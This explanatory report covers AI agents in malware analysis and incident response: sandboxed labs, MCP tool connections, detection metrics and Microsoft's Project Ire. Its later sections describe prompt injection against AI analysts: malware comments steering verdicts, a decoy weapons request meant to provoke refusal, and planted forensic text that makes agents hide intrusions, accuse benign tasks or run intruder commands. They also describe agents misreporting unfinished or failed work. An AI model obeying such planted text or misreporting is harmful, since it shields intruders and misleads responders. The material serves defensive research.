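# AI models in incident response and malware forensics: analysis, reconstruction, cleanup and the problem of refusals

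## What incident responders do and how a language-model agent works

Incident response is the work an organisation does after someone has broken into its computers. Responders confirm the break-in, find out what the intruder did, stop the damage, remove every means of access the intruder has and return the systems to service. They spend much of their time on malware, which is software designed to spy on, damage or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. They spend much of the rest on forensics, the recovery of evidence from disks, memory and logs.

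Responders now hand parts of this work to agents, which are language models that run in a loop, calling tools, reading the output and choosing the next step. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 on security agents, whose uses include malware analysis and incident response. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that the subject also matters in practice.

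### One incident from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small company's firewall records a computer in the accounts office connecting every ten minutes, day and night, to an internet address that nobody recognises.

In **detection**, responders decide whether an event is an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks security rules. To identify incidents, responders look for indicators of compromise, technical traces suggesting that an attack is coming, under way or over. Examples include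 a network address or a file's hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Here the company looks up the address, finds that another victim reported it last month, and declares an incident.

**Analysis** must produce a timeline of what happened, the machines involved at each point, and the root cause. The responder makes a disk image, a complete copy of the computer's storage that can include remnants of deleted files, and a memory image, a copy of its working memory at that moment, including running programs, open connections and sometimes passwords. The responder finds in the images a small program that arrived nine days earlier in an email attachment. Its regular connections are the command-and-control channel, through which the intruder sends instructions to the machine. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues intruders' methods, notes that intruders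 commonly disguise these connections as normal traffic. The responder also finds a setting that restarts the program at every login. This is persistence, which MITRE's *Persistence* entry defines as the techniques that maintain an intruder's access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

Analysis also has to establish how far the intrusion reached, which Nelson and colleagues call one of the hardest parts of the job. They advise searching machines the intruder might have targeted as well as those known to be affected, because a superficial search can leave the intrusion running unnoticed elsewhere. In the invented case, the same file turns up on a second computer, and the file server's log shows a login at three in the morning with the accountant's password.

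**Containment** has to stop the spread while keeping the evidence usable, and these aims can conflict. Switching the computer off stops the intruder but wipes the memory, while disconnecting the network cable stops remote control and preserves the memory. For rented cloud machines, course slides on samsclass.info likewise recommend taking a snapshot instead of powering off. Some organisations delay containment so they can watch the intruder and learn more, which Nelson and colleagues describe as dangerous because the intruder may use the time to reach other systems. The company isolates both computers and suspends the accountant's account.

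**Eradication** must remove every way for the intruder to get back in. The responder deletes the program and its restart setting from both computers, replaces the stolen password and fixes whatever weakness let the attachment run. Eradication fails if the list of affected machines is incomplete, even if the responder carefully cleans every machine on it.

**Recovery** returns verified systems to normal use. Restoring the accounts computer from last week's backup would bring the program back, because it arrived nine days ago. Nelson and colleagues therefore tell organisations to check backups for indicators of compromise before restoring from them, and to monitor the restored systems afterwards. They add that an organisation may have to replace hardware if the intruder is highly sophisticated and some of their methods remain unknown. Recovery often takes weeks or months, and it can begin while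 other parts of the response are still going on.

### Reading a disguised program

The program from the accounts computer is machine code, instructions for a processor. The author's source code, with its helpful names and comments, is missing. A decompiler turns the machine code into approximate, readable source code, though usually with invented names such as "function 212" in place of the author's.

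Static analysis means studying a program without running it. The analyst reads the text fragments inside the file, the operating-system functions it can call and the decompiled code. This can reveal behaviour that the program would show only on a particular date or machine. Dynamic analysis means running the program in isolation and recording what it does, such as the files it writes, the processes it starts and the addresses it contacts. The record is direct evidence, but only of one run. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) tells analysts to ask whether each claim rests on a text string, on code capable of the behaviour, or on an observation of the sample doing it. An internet address inside a file is weak evidence that the program ever contacts it, much weaker than a recorded connection.

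Malware authors obstruct static analysis by obfuscating, or disguising, their code. A common method is packing, which MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) describes as compressing or encrypting an executable file. Packing changes the file's signature, so a detector that searches for a known pattern may miss a repacked copy of familiar malware. The packed program usually has to unpack itself in memory before it can run, so a memory image may contain readable code when the file on disk does not.

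A rootkit hides programs, files or network connections by intercepting the operating-system calls that report them and altering the replies. According to MITRE's *Rootkit* entry, it can operate in ordinary user programs, in the kernel at the core of the operating system, or below that in the firmware that starts the machine. A responder who lists the programs running on an infected computer may therefore get a false list. Responders can avoid relying on the altered replies by examining disk and memory images on a separate, clean machine.

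### How the agent loop works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. As a result, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the model proposes a list of steps and a person carries them out one at a time, while the model works from incomplete information. In an agent, ordinary software around the model runs the tools instead of the person and feeds their output back to the model.

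For the file from the accounts office, the responder might start by asking what the program does and whether it contacts an outside server. The surrounding software passes the question to the model, along with a description of each available tool. The model responds with a structured request to run a tool that identifies file types. The software runs the tool on the file and adds the result to the model's next input. The result shows a Windows program with almost no readable text inside, so the model hypothesizes that the file is packed and requests an unpacking tool. If that fails, it requests another or writes a short script. Once it has readable code, it asks the decompiler for the functions that open network connections, finds the address from the firewall log in one of them, and checks whether the surrounding code could reach it. The loop ends when the model produces a report, or when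 a person or a time limit stops it.

Nie and colleagues describe this as a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting. Human analysts work in a similar way, inspecting evidence, forming a hypothesis, running a tool and revising. One difference is that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, so long tool outputs crowd out earlier findings. Some agents keep notes outside that window, such as a record of places already searched, and consult them before choosing the next step.

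Recorded sessions show how many steps an analysis can take. Zeltser's *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer* describes an agent that received a 26-megabyte file posing as a Chrome installer. Over two sessions and 27 tool calls, it identified a hidden command-and-control channel and a genuine Chrome installer included as a decoy, then worked out a proprietary archive format to list the files inside. Zeltser's *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer* describes an agent, working largely on its own, that needed more than 30 calls to rebuild a hidden program from fragments and identify it as software that steals information. Both demonstrations, by the person who built the toolkit, show that a long chain of steps can succeed, but not how often it fails.

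### Connecting a model to a decompiler

Each analysis tool has its own commands and output format, and linking every tool separately to every model would be tedious. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting them. A small program called an MCP server publishes a list of the operations a tool offers, and any agent that supports the protocol can read the list and call those operations through the server. The July 2026 release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building such connections.

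A call is a short message containing the name of an operation and its arguments, for instance "decompile" and the name of a function. The July 2026 version has no continuing session between agent and server, so each message must be complete in itself. When work has to carry over between calls, the server can issue a label for it, which the model includes in later calls. A server can also reply with a request for user input, such as a confirmation, before it proceeds. This is a convenient way to require human approval before a suspicious program runs.

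REMnux, a free Linux toolkit for malware analysis, comes with a connector to Ghidra, a widely used decompiler, and an MCP server for its own collection of more than 200 tools, including some for examining memory images. A forensic suite connects to an agent in the same way, but with operations such as "list the processes in this memory image" instead of "decompile this function".

An agent with access to analysis tools can still easily misread their output. Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* gives the example of GetProcAddress, a Windows function that one tool lists as a capability of the file under study. Most Windows programs use this function, including harmless ones, so the REMnux server adds a reminder of this to the result. Many analysis tools also return an exit code that normally signals an error when they find something, so a generic connector would record the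 finding as a failure. When total output exceeds about 32 kilobytes, the server returns a summary and saves the full text to files. This keeps the output from filling the context window, but the summary may omit an important detail.

### Where the model runs, and what can stop it

A hosted model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on its provider's computers. The agent sends text to it over the internet and receives text back, under the provider's usage rules. An organisation can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as one from the LLaMA or DeepSeek family, and run the model on its own machines.

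For a responder, the first difference between hosted and local models is confidentiality. With a hosted model, as Zeltser points out, the malware sample can stay in the laboratory, but the text that tools extract from it goes to the provider and may include a victim's data. A local open-weight model avoids this transfer, but the organisation has to supply the hardware and maintain the system.

The choice also affects what happens when a request looks dangerous. In a refusal, the model declines because its training has led it to treat the request as one it should not fulfil. In a classifier block, a separate filter examines the request or the answer and stops it, regardless of what the model would have said. Both may look the same to the responder, as an investigation that halts partway through, but fixing a refusal means changing the model's training, while fixing a block means changing the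 filter's settings. Downloading an open-weight model avoids the provider's filter, but the model may still refuse, because any tendency to refuse is part of its parameters.

### Counting correct alarms

Researchers commonly use two measures to test a detector, whether human or machine. Suppose the responder runs a detector on 1,000 files from the accounts computer, of which 20 are malicious. It raises 25 alarms, 15 for malicious files and 10 for clean ones.

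Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real threats that the detector finds, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The ten mistaken alarms are false positives, and the five missed files are false negatives. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 980 of the 1,000 files correctly, compared with 985 for this one.

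Precision also depends on how rare the threats are. If the same detector scans 100,000 files containing the same 20 malicious ones, and still flags about 1% of clean files, it will raise roughly 1,020 false alarms alongside its 15 correct ones. Its precision falls from 60% to about 1.4%. Results from a test set in which half the files are malicious are therefore a poor guide to performance on a real disk.

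### Why the work suits language models, and why it is dangerous for them

Language models are attractive for incident response mostly because of the volume of evidence. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, published in 2006 when disks were much smaller, gives the example of a firewall log with millions of records, only five of which relate to the event in question, and notes that one hard drive may hold hundreds of thousands of files. Conventional software can filter this material when the responder knows what pattern to look for. Someone has to read and compare the rest, which is a mixture of code, log entries, configuration files and email, and run the same few procedures on it repeatedly. Language models can read all of these and write the small scripts that make a repeated procedure reliable.

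The intruder wrote some of the material the agent reads. A malware sample can contain text meant to manipulate the model, an attack called prompt injection. A human analyst would see an instruction inside a suspicious file as a curiosity, but an agent may follow it and use its tools to carry it out. The REMnux documentation therefore treats isolation and the analyst's judgement as the main defences, ahead of any protection in the software.

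Ordinary mistakes also cause harm. A false positive can take a working server offline, and a false negative can leave an intruder inside a network its owners believe is clean. Some errors are hard to spot in a fluent report. Zeltser warns analysts to check that an agent has not reported that a tool found nothing when it actually crashed or timed out.

Findings may also have to serve as evidence before a court, a regulator or an employer's disciplinary panel. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to record their actions and to preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect. Where legal proceedings are possible, NIST calls for a chain of custody, a record of who held each item and when. It also expects analysts to test every plausible explanation of an event and to say when the data do not yet support a conclusion. An agent that produces a convincing story from partial logs fails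 that standard even if the story is true. Nie and colleagues conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

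## Setting up a safe lab for an AI agent that reads hostile files

The limits on an agent have to come mostly from the machines, permissions and records around it, and the responder should set those limits before opening a sample. In the accounts-office case, the responder has one suspicious program and disk and memory images from two computers. Opening the program on an ordinary laptop could infect it. An agent with free access to the images could alter them, and an agent that uses a hosted model sends part of what it reads to another company.

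### Isolating the machines

Analysts usually work in a virtual machine, a disposable simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Portland State University tells students never to analyse malware on their own machine or any system they care about, and to disable the virtual machine's network access or filter it heavily. A sample with an open connection could spread to neighbouring machines, or contact its operator and reveal the investigation.

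In guidance from September 2026, Zeltser adds a snapshot, a saved copy of each system's clean state that the analyst can restore after every sample. Restoring it undoes any changes made by the sample or the agent, such as scripts the agent wrote and tools it installed.

Network isolation is harder with an agent because a hosted model has to be reached over the internet. Zeltser recommends running the agent inside the lab, since a sample may contain text that hijacks it, and allowing only the connections it needs, such as the one to the AI provider. REMnux's documentation also describes running the agent on the analyst's workstation and having it send commands into the lab, which then needs no internet access. The drawback is a small chance that hostile tool output will influence an agent that is on the same machine as the analyst's own files. One of the REMnux connector's tools copies a file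 of up to 200 megabytes from the workstation into the lab, given only the file's location. A hijacked agent could use it to read private files, so REMnux provides an option that restricts these transfers.

Zeltser's arrangement is the safer default for hostile material because the analyst's files stay out of reach and there is only one outbound connection to monitor. Running a local model on the same isolated network would eliminate that connection.

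The connector itself offers little protection. According to REMnux's source code, the connector blocks one trick with malformed file paths and a few commands that would destroy the session. REMnux deliberately left open many other ways to run arbitrary code because analysts need them for legitimate work. If an analyst leaves saved passwords or a shared office folder inside the virtual machine, the agent can therefore access them, and possibly the sample can too.

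### Protecting the evidence and logging the agent

The disk images may be needed as evidence, so the responder must be able to show that nobody changed them. Responders usually compute a hash of the original image, store the original where the agent cannot write, and give the agent a read-only copy. If the copy still has the same hash at the end, its contents have not changed. Files that the agent extracts go into a separate folder and get their own hashes. A file system that rejects every write protects the evidence much better than an instruction to leave it alone, which a confused or hijacked model can ignore.

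The same reasoning applies to tools. An agent that builds a timeline needs to list files and search logs, but it does not need to delete anything, change an account or connect to other machines. Zeltser recommends that the agent ask for approval before it uploads files, installs tools or runs the sample. Uploads need particular care because some public scanning services share submitted files with their customers, which can expose a victim's documents or warn an intruder who is watching for the file. Zeltser also suggests capping the running time so that an agent working alone cannot retry a failing approach for hours.

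The lab should log every tool call outside the agent's reach, recording the time, arguments, output and any error. Red Hat's *MCP security* recommends such an audit trail for investigating incidents and for checking that an agent has no more access than it needs. For malware analysis, Zeltser tells analysts to have the agent cite the tool output behind each finding, then confirm that the output is in the log. *Agentic-DART* (Juwon1405, 2026), a competition entry, combines read-only tools with a log in which each record carries a hash linking it to the previous one. Editing an old record breaks the chain, but the chain cannot show that the record was accurate in the first place.

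### Dividing the work between agent and analyst

Zeltser distinguishes agent-led work, in which the agent plans the analysis, runs the tools and interprets their output, from analyst-led work, in which the analyst makes the plan and both run tools and interpret results. In both, the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Even agent-led work therefore needs an analyst who could have done much of the analysis by hand, and Zeltser tells analysts to learn assembly, the readable form of machine code, so that they can check an agent's interpretation of it.

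The tasks that Zeltser would delegate mostly produce something a person can inspect. They include first drafts of findings and reports, explanations of decompiled functions, searches through behaviour logs, and rules for finding the same malware on other systems. Zeltser prefers that the agent write a script to decode hidden text. The analyst can read the script, and it gives the same answer each time, whereas text decoded directly by the model may be a guess.

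An agent may also adopt the verdict that a question implies, so Zeltser advises neutral descriptions and bounded questions. "What does function 212 do with its input?" is better than "How does this malware steal passwords?" An analyst who already has a theory should ask the agent for alternatives and a test of each one.

Zeltser similarly hides earlier reports from the agent because it may reuse their conclusions. Suppose another company's report put the accounts-office program in the wrong malware family. An agent that reads the report first may look for that family's features, find something similar and confirm the label. The responder then appears to have two analyses that agree, but the second depends on the first. Outside intelligence is still useful, especially when it is newer than the model's training. Zeltser asks analysts who use it to check which findings the agent derived from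 the sample itself. If a session goes wrong, they can start a new one with only the findings they want the agent to consider.

Some of the checks are for simple mistakes. An internet address in the results may come from a tool's banner or help text rather than the sample. An agent with twenty files to examine may report that it has finished after fifteen. When a claim turns out to be false, the agent should drop it and recheck every conclusion that relied on it.

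### Comparing hosted and local models

According to Cyber Triage's *DFIR + AI*, a guide from a maker of forensic software, organisations choose local models mainly because their lab has no outside connection or their policies forbid sending data to vendors. A hosted model can be acceptable when the provider's terms protect the data, so analysts have to read those terms. REMnux warns that the free default model in its pre-installed agent might use submitted data for training, and suggests switching to another model.

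A local model can be much slower than a hosted one. Cyber Triage asked the hosted Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model running on a local machine, to summarize web activity on a training disk image. Claude took about 30 seconds and the local model took over 25 minutes. Cyber Triage adds that small models reason less well and have less information about particular files and hashes. The speed test used one prompt on one computer, and Anthropic has since replaced the hosted model, so the result mainly shows what happens when a responder tries a small model on ordinary hardware.

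Better hardware narrows the gap but costs more. Cyber Triage recommends at least 16 gigabytes of memory for the model it tested, which has nine billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, those parameters take up about 4.5 gigabytes. An open-weight model with 235 billion parameters would need almost 120 gigabytes at the same compression, plus working memory, which requires specialised equipment. With a hosted model, the organisation pays for use instead, and long investigations can become expensive because the agent resends much of its accumulated record at each step.

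General rankings are not enough to choose a model. *Sorry, I can't help with that*, an August 2026 newsletter from Cisco's security research group Talos, reports a test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work. The researchers found no clear winner, and higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. They advise organisations to run a small set of representative cases several times, with their own prompts and tools, and to record quality, cost, time, consistency and the share of usable answers.

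### Text in the sample that addresses the model

Isolation limits what a sample can do to machines, but it does not stop prompt injection, because the agent has to read the sample's text to do its job. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, and today's models cannot reliably separate the two. An intruder can therefore benefit without the malware escaping from the lab, by planting text that makes the agent report the file as harmless.

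Malware authors already plant text meant to manipulate AI models that read their code. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traced such text through 84 samples in four malware families, which Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest case was a short comment in a script, a note that the computer skips when it runs the program. Over the next 15 months, Cisco Talos found the same comment in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is unreliable by the standards of other evasion methods, but worth trying when all it takes is adding or copying a line of text.

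*GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to install further malware. The script's author had added a comment with a decoy request for weapons help, which models decline to give. ESET interprets the comment as an attempt to make a model refuse the task before it reaches the malicious code, instead of giving a false verdict.

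ESET has good grounds for that interpretation. The comment has no effect when the script runs, and in other recent attacks the same group checked whether its victims were running well-known analysis tools. ESET's finding is therefore good evidence that attackers expect to meet AI analysts, but it does not show how often the comment works. According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), public reporting does not identify any model or security product that the comment defeated. Fetterman's 35% cannot be used as an estimate, because it describes the best techniques in a different set of samples.

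When such a comment works, the software around the model is partly at fault. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), a June analysis of an earlier case, describes weak systems that feed the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, so the model may refuse or classify the file before it reaches the malware. Pattern searches, code parsing and behavioural rules still work on the same file because they do not respond to a comment's meaning. A refusal helps the attacker only if the system then passes the file as harmless or leaves it in a queue that nobody reads.

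### Planted text in forensic records

Hostile text can reach an agent even if the responder never gives it a malware sample. Intruders leave text in file names, log entries and settings on a compromised computer, and a forensic agent collects it as evidence. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), presented at the Black Hat Asia conference, tested what an intruder could achieve this way. Nakajima, who handles incidents at the Japanese company NTT DATA, connected an agent to Velociraptor, a tool responders use to collect evidence from many machines and run commands on them. The lab contained a compromised Windows computer and a Linux system reachable from it.

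Nakajima planted text in places the agent would examine during a normal investigation, such as the list of scheduled tasks. The text manipulated the agent even though tool results reach it in a structured format, which many people had presumed would resist this kind of attack. In Nakajima's demonstrations, the agent omitted malicious activity from its findings, reported a legitimate Windows task as malicious, and used Velociraptor's high privileges on the intruder's behalf. In the last case, the intruder could run commands, move to the Linux machine and send data out. An agent with broad permissions can therefore spread a break-in to machines the intruder had not yet reached.

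Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding malicious activity, testing four models with four phrasings of the analyst's request. Each combination was run 50 times, for a total of 800 trials.

| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps and structured answer | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
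| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The same planted text never succeeded against Qwen3-235B under a strict request but succeeded every time under two other requests. Nakajima attributes the difference to the strict request's required answer format and fixed objectives, which leave less room for a diversion. Under that request, the text still succeeded against gpt-oss-120B in six of 50 trials (12%), although the slides describe the rate as about zero across all the models. Even zero successes in 50 trials would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%.

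Unlike the others, the strict request listed the steps, fixed the format and included a sample answer with the verdict "suspicious". The experiment does not establish which of these differences affected the results. The sample answer may have pushed the models towards raising an alarm, and the slides give no rate of false alarms on clean machines. A structured answer is easy to ask for and probably worth requiring. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

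Nakajima chose open-weight models for the demonstrations because forensic data is sensitive. Running a model locally keeps that data confidential but doesn't stop planted text from misleading the model, and Qwen3-235B was among the easiest to mislead.

### When the agent gives evidence the wrong role

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) examines a wider class of failure, which it calls representation-confusion attacks, and controls that might stop them. In these attacks, the tools extract something correctly from a program, but the agent then gives it an unjustified role. The agent may treat text from the file as an instruction, a weak observation as proof, or an unconfirmed note as an established fact. Santos-Grueiro built harmless test programs in matched versions that behaved the same in recorded checks but exposed different text to the analyst, so any change in the agent's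 conclusions had to come from what it read.

Santos-Grueiro tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 new programs. Text planted in the programs led the models to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, while they never proposed it for the clean versions. Labelling everything from the program as data and keeping it apart from the analyst's instructions reduced the unsafe proposals to 15 of 40.

The remaining 15 proposals went to a separate, ordinary program, which checked each requested tool call against a list of permitted tools, the analyst's authorisation and resource limits. It denied all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests from the analyst. The model could still be influenced, but the program prevented that influence from leading to an action. However, only eight of the 40 legitimate requests ended in a successful analysis by the study's criterion.

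The attacks succeeded much less often elsewhere in the study. In an exploratory round with 30 programs, four models adopted the planted conclusion or action in 38 of 480 cases without special protection, and in 28 of 480 with several defences combined. In a later round, the hostile text reached the model in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. Given these results and Nakajima's range from 0% to 100%, nobody can give a general success rate for such attacks. The rate depends on the model, the task, the wording of the request and how the software presents the evidence, so a responder has to test the system actually in use.

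Santos-Grueiro also examined stored notes, which bears on Zeltser's advice to hide earlier reports. In eight of 16 drafts, the models tried to save an unproven hypothesis as a validated fact, and a separate check downgraded all eight. When the models later retrieved the correctly saved hypotheses without new evidence, they never tried to upgrade them. In this small test the errors occurred when the models wrote the notes, so an agent's records should store each claim's status with its text. The study used synthetic programs and short, bounded tasks, and did not test long investigations with real malware.

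### Rules for handling hostile text

The first rule is to treat everything from the sample or the compromised machine as data, never as an instruction. Fetterman sees this as a reason to redesign AI analysis tools rather than remove them. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that the architecture of models prevents them from separating untrusted data from safe instructions, which makes agents unfit for safety-critical defence. The experiments partly support both positions. Santos-Grueiro showed that separate software can stop a misled agent from acting, but protecting the agent's conclusions is harder. Nakajima recommends Velociraptor's more limited investigator role, which prevents the intruder from running commands through the agent, but the agent can still hide findings or make false accusations. A person therefore still has to review its conclusions,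 especially when they are reassuring.

Filters can miss hostile text, although Fetterman argues that it is always detectable because the model must be able to read it. Santos-Grueiro cites tests by Crawford and McClure in which filters caught all 20 attacks in a plain list of a program's text strings but only 15 of 24 in decompiled functions. Attacks adapted to a trained classifier evaded it in 13 of 20 cases. A filter is therefore a poor basis for deciding that a file is safe, but it is useful as an alarm because harmless software rarely contains instructions addressed to an AI analyst. Cisco Talos searches for such instructions as a sign of malware.

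The system needs a separate status for files that the model refused, failed to finish or read only in part, so that nobody mistakes them for clean files. ESET describes a malicious software package padded with so much repeated text that it might exhaust a model's context window before the harmful code appeared, and warns that attackers could also use awkwardly structured files that tools cut short. A verdict should therefore record how much of the file the agent examined. A result such as "no malicious behaviour found in the first tenth" may be accurate, but a dashboard may display it as "no threat".

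When an automated system refuses to process a file, the case should go to a person, as BugsToday recommends. Cisco Talos agrees but points out that the wait gives the attacker time. The responder can limit the damage by isolating the affected computer in the meantime. A refusal does not prove that anyone planted something in the file to trigger it, because hosted models also refuse ordinary defensive requests. Zeltser suggests retrying, narrowing the request or joining the provider's programme for researchers. Even if a retry succeeds, the original refusal should stay in the log, because its cause may be a clue.

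Finally, a second method has to check the first using independent evidence. In one set of cases, Santos-Grueiro planted text suggesting that a program had a capability it lacked. Three common tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, each displayed information derived from that text. When the models saw one tool at a time, a rule that counted supporting records never accepted the false claim. When they saw all three together, the rule accepted it in 32 of 32 cases because it counted the related records as separate support. A stricter rule that first grouped records with a common origin rejected all 32 false claims and kept all 32 true ones, although it could only group records whose connections the software had recorded.

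Adding more tools or agents is therefore no substitute for a different kind of observation. If the agent sees the word "password" in the accounts-office program and concludes that the program steals passwords, another decompiler will show the same word. The responder should look for code that reads the stored passwords, or run the program in isolation and record whether it opens them. Santos-Grueiro also cites Chang and colleagues, who found that planted text led a single agent to run an attacker's code in 2–4% of attempts, and a team of cooperating agents in 72–80%. In an interview about GuardBreaker for *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, said that some older layers of defence may be cheaper, easier to set up and more reliable than a complex model.

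## Deciding whether a file is malicious

Once the lab is ready, the responder in the accounts-office case first has to determine whether the unfamiliar program is malicious. If it is, the company will block it everywhere and search for other copies; otherwise, the responder has to look elsewhere for the cause of the connections. Antivirus software quickly classifies files that match a known hash or code pattern. Agents are most useful for the remaining files, which would otherwise wait for a human reverse engineer.

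A verdict on whether a file is malicious is hard to check. A coding agent can run a test to see whether its program works, but Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* points out that malware classification has no equivalent test, only expert review. Many behaviours, such as protection against reverse engineering, are also ambiguous because they appear in both malicious and legitimate software.

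*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) gives an example from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines. Its AI system, Code Insight, examined the Hopper decompiler's MCP server, which keeps a connection open and accepts commands through it. Code Insight described this behaviour accurately but wrongly called the file malicious. A reviewer could work out what the file was from the description, but not from the verdict alone.

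*MARS* (Choi, 2026) notes that a model's written explanation does not prove how it reached its verdict. Choi tested a more transparent design in which the model lists claims about the program's behaviour, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula adds them into a score. An analyst can see which claims produced the score and recalculate it with different weights, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. Across six models, this design was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than asking directly for a verdict. The formula also does not verify the claims, so with either design an analyst has to check the cited evidence in the file itself.

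### How Project Ire reaches a verdict

Project Ire, an agent Microsoft introduced in August 2025, classifies a program without any information about its origin or purpose. It starts with triage, in which automated tools identify the file type, its structure and the parts that deserve attention. Angr and Ghidra then reconstruct the program's control-flow graph, a map of the paths execution can take. The agent uses this map to organise the rest of its work.

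Next, the language model goes through the important functions one by one. It can call several decompilers, sandboxes that analyse memory, and a search tool for documentation. Each result goes into a "chain of evidence", a log that shows how the model reached its conclusion. Before finalising its report, the model can use a validator to check the report's claims against this log and against statements written by Microsoft's reverse engineers. It then classifies the file as malicious or benign.

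Microsoft published extracts from two reports. One, on a rootkit, describes a function that alters the start of another program so that execution jumps elsewhere, a common way to inject code. The function's label ends in what appears to be its address, so an analyst can find the code and check the description. The report's wording is more tentative for a function that fetches web pages, which "could be" used for command and control, and it contains no conclusion about some functions that communicate with device drivers.

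The other report concerns a tool for disabling antivirus software. Ire correctly found a list of antivirus process names and the code that shuts those processes down. It also misread an unrelated function as a defence against debugging, and the validator flagged that claim as unsupported. Microsoft later fixed the problem by changing the decompiler's rules. The validator can catch claims that go beyond the evidence, but it may miss errors that a faulty tool has already put into the log.

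### Results on easy and hard files

Microsoft first tested Ire on Windows drivers, which let the operating system control devices and which intruders sometimes exploit to get around security controls. The malicious drivers came from a public database and the benign ones from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the files correctly, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and flagged 2% of the benign drivers as malicious.

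In the harder test, Ire examined nearly 4,000 files that no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify and that human experts were due to review. All were newer than the models' training data. Precision was 0.89 and the false-positive rate was 4%, but recall fell to 0.26, so Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware. This result matters more to responders, who need an agent mainly for files that simpler tools cannot classify.

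These error rates are more than a year old. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still gives only the driver figures and says that Ire "will ship" within Defender, Microsoft's line of security products. It mentions several "conviction cases", the company's term for detections strong enough to justify automatic blocking, whereas the 2025 announcement described one. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, reports several cases in which the agent disagreed with a human expert and turned out to be right. These cases do not show whether the agent or the expert is more reliable without a count of the disagreements in which the expert was right.

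The most detailed recent result concerns a single file. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a variant of LOTUSLITE, a Windows backdoor. Only one of 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the file on 28 May 2026, and seven of 70 did a week later. In one run, Ire called the file malicious and described how it installed itself, restarted at login and exchanged commands with its operator. The description matched the security company Acronis's analysis of the same malware family.

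The file also contained misleading text. One function's name suggested that it worked with a network driver, but the code only created a setting that restarts the program at login. Ire flagged the name as suspicious but did not report that the program intercepted network traffic. It also did not attribute the file to anyone, although the file contained the name of a known hacking group, which anyone could have planted. The case is good evidence that Ire can recognise malware that most engines miss, but little evidence of how often it does, because Microsoft's researchers had gone looking for files that behaved like LOTUSLITE and already had reason to suspect this one.

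### How the share of malicious files changes the result

Because precision falls as malware becomes rarer, an organisation has to recalculate a published precision for its own mix of files. Let *r* be recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of files that are malicious. The detector correctly flags a share *rp* of all files and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *p*), so

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

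Microsoft's figures for the hard files fit this formula only if about 55% of those files were malicious, or between about 50% and 60% allowing for rounding in the published figures. Most collections of files contain far less malware. If only 1% of 4,000 files were malicious, Ire would find about 10 of the 40 malicious files and raise about 158 false alarms at the same recall and false-positive rate, for a precision of about 6%. With its recall and false-positive rate on the drivers, precision at the same 1% share would be about 30%.

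These are calculations from rounded figures, not test results. They assume that the error rates stay the same when the mix of files changes, but Ire would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary office software than on files chosen because other tools had failed on them.

The share of files that are malicious can be low in practice. On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal ran Code Insight on all 9,981 programs for Apple devices that it received for the first time that day. Code Insight flagged 164 of them, or 1.6%, and the antivirus engines flagged 67. Manual review found that 30 of the antivirus detections were mistakes by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. Code Insight also found malware that every engine had missed, including a Mac program that downloads a script and sends stolen data to its operator.

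Many of the system's other detections were adware, game cheats or generators of pirated licence keys, so the count depends partly on what an organisation considers malicious. The day's results show that the system is useful, but Quintero and colleagues do not report how many of the 164 flags were correct or how much malware the system missed.

### What other tests measure

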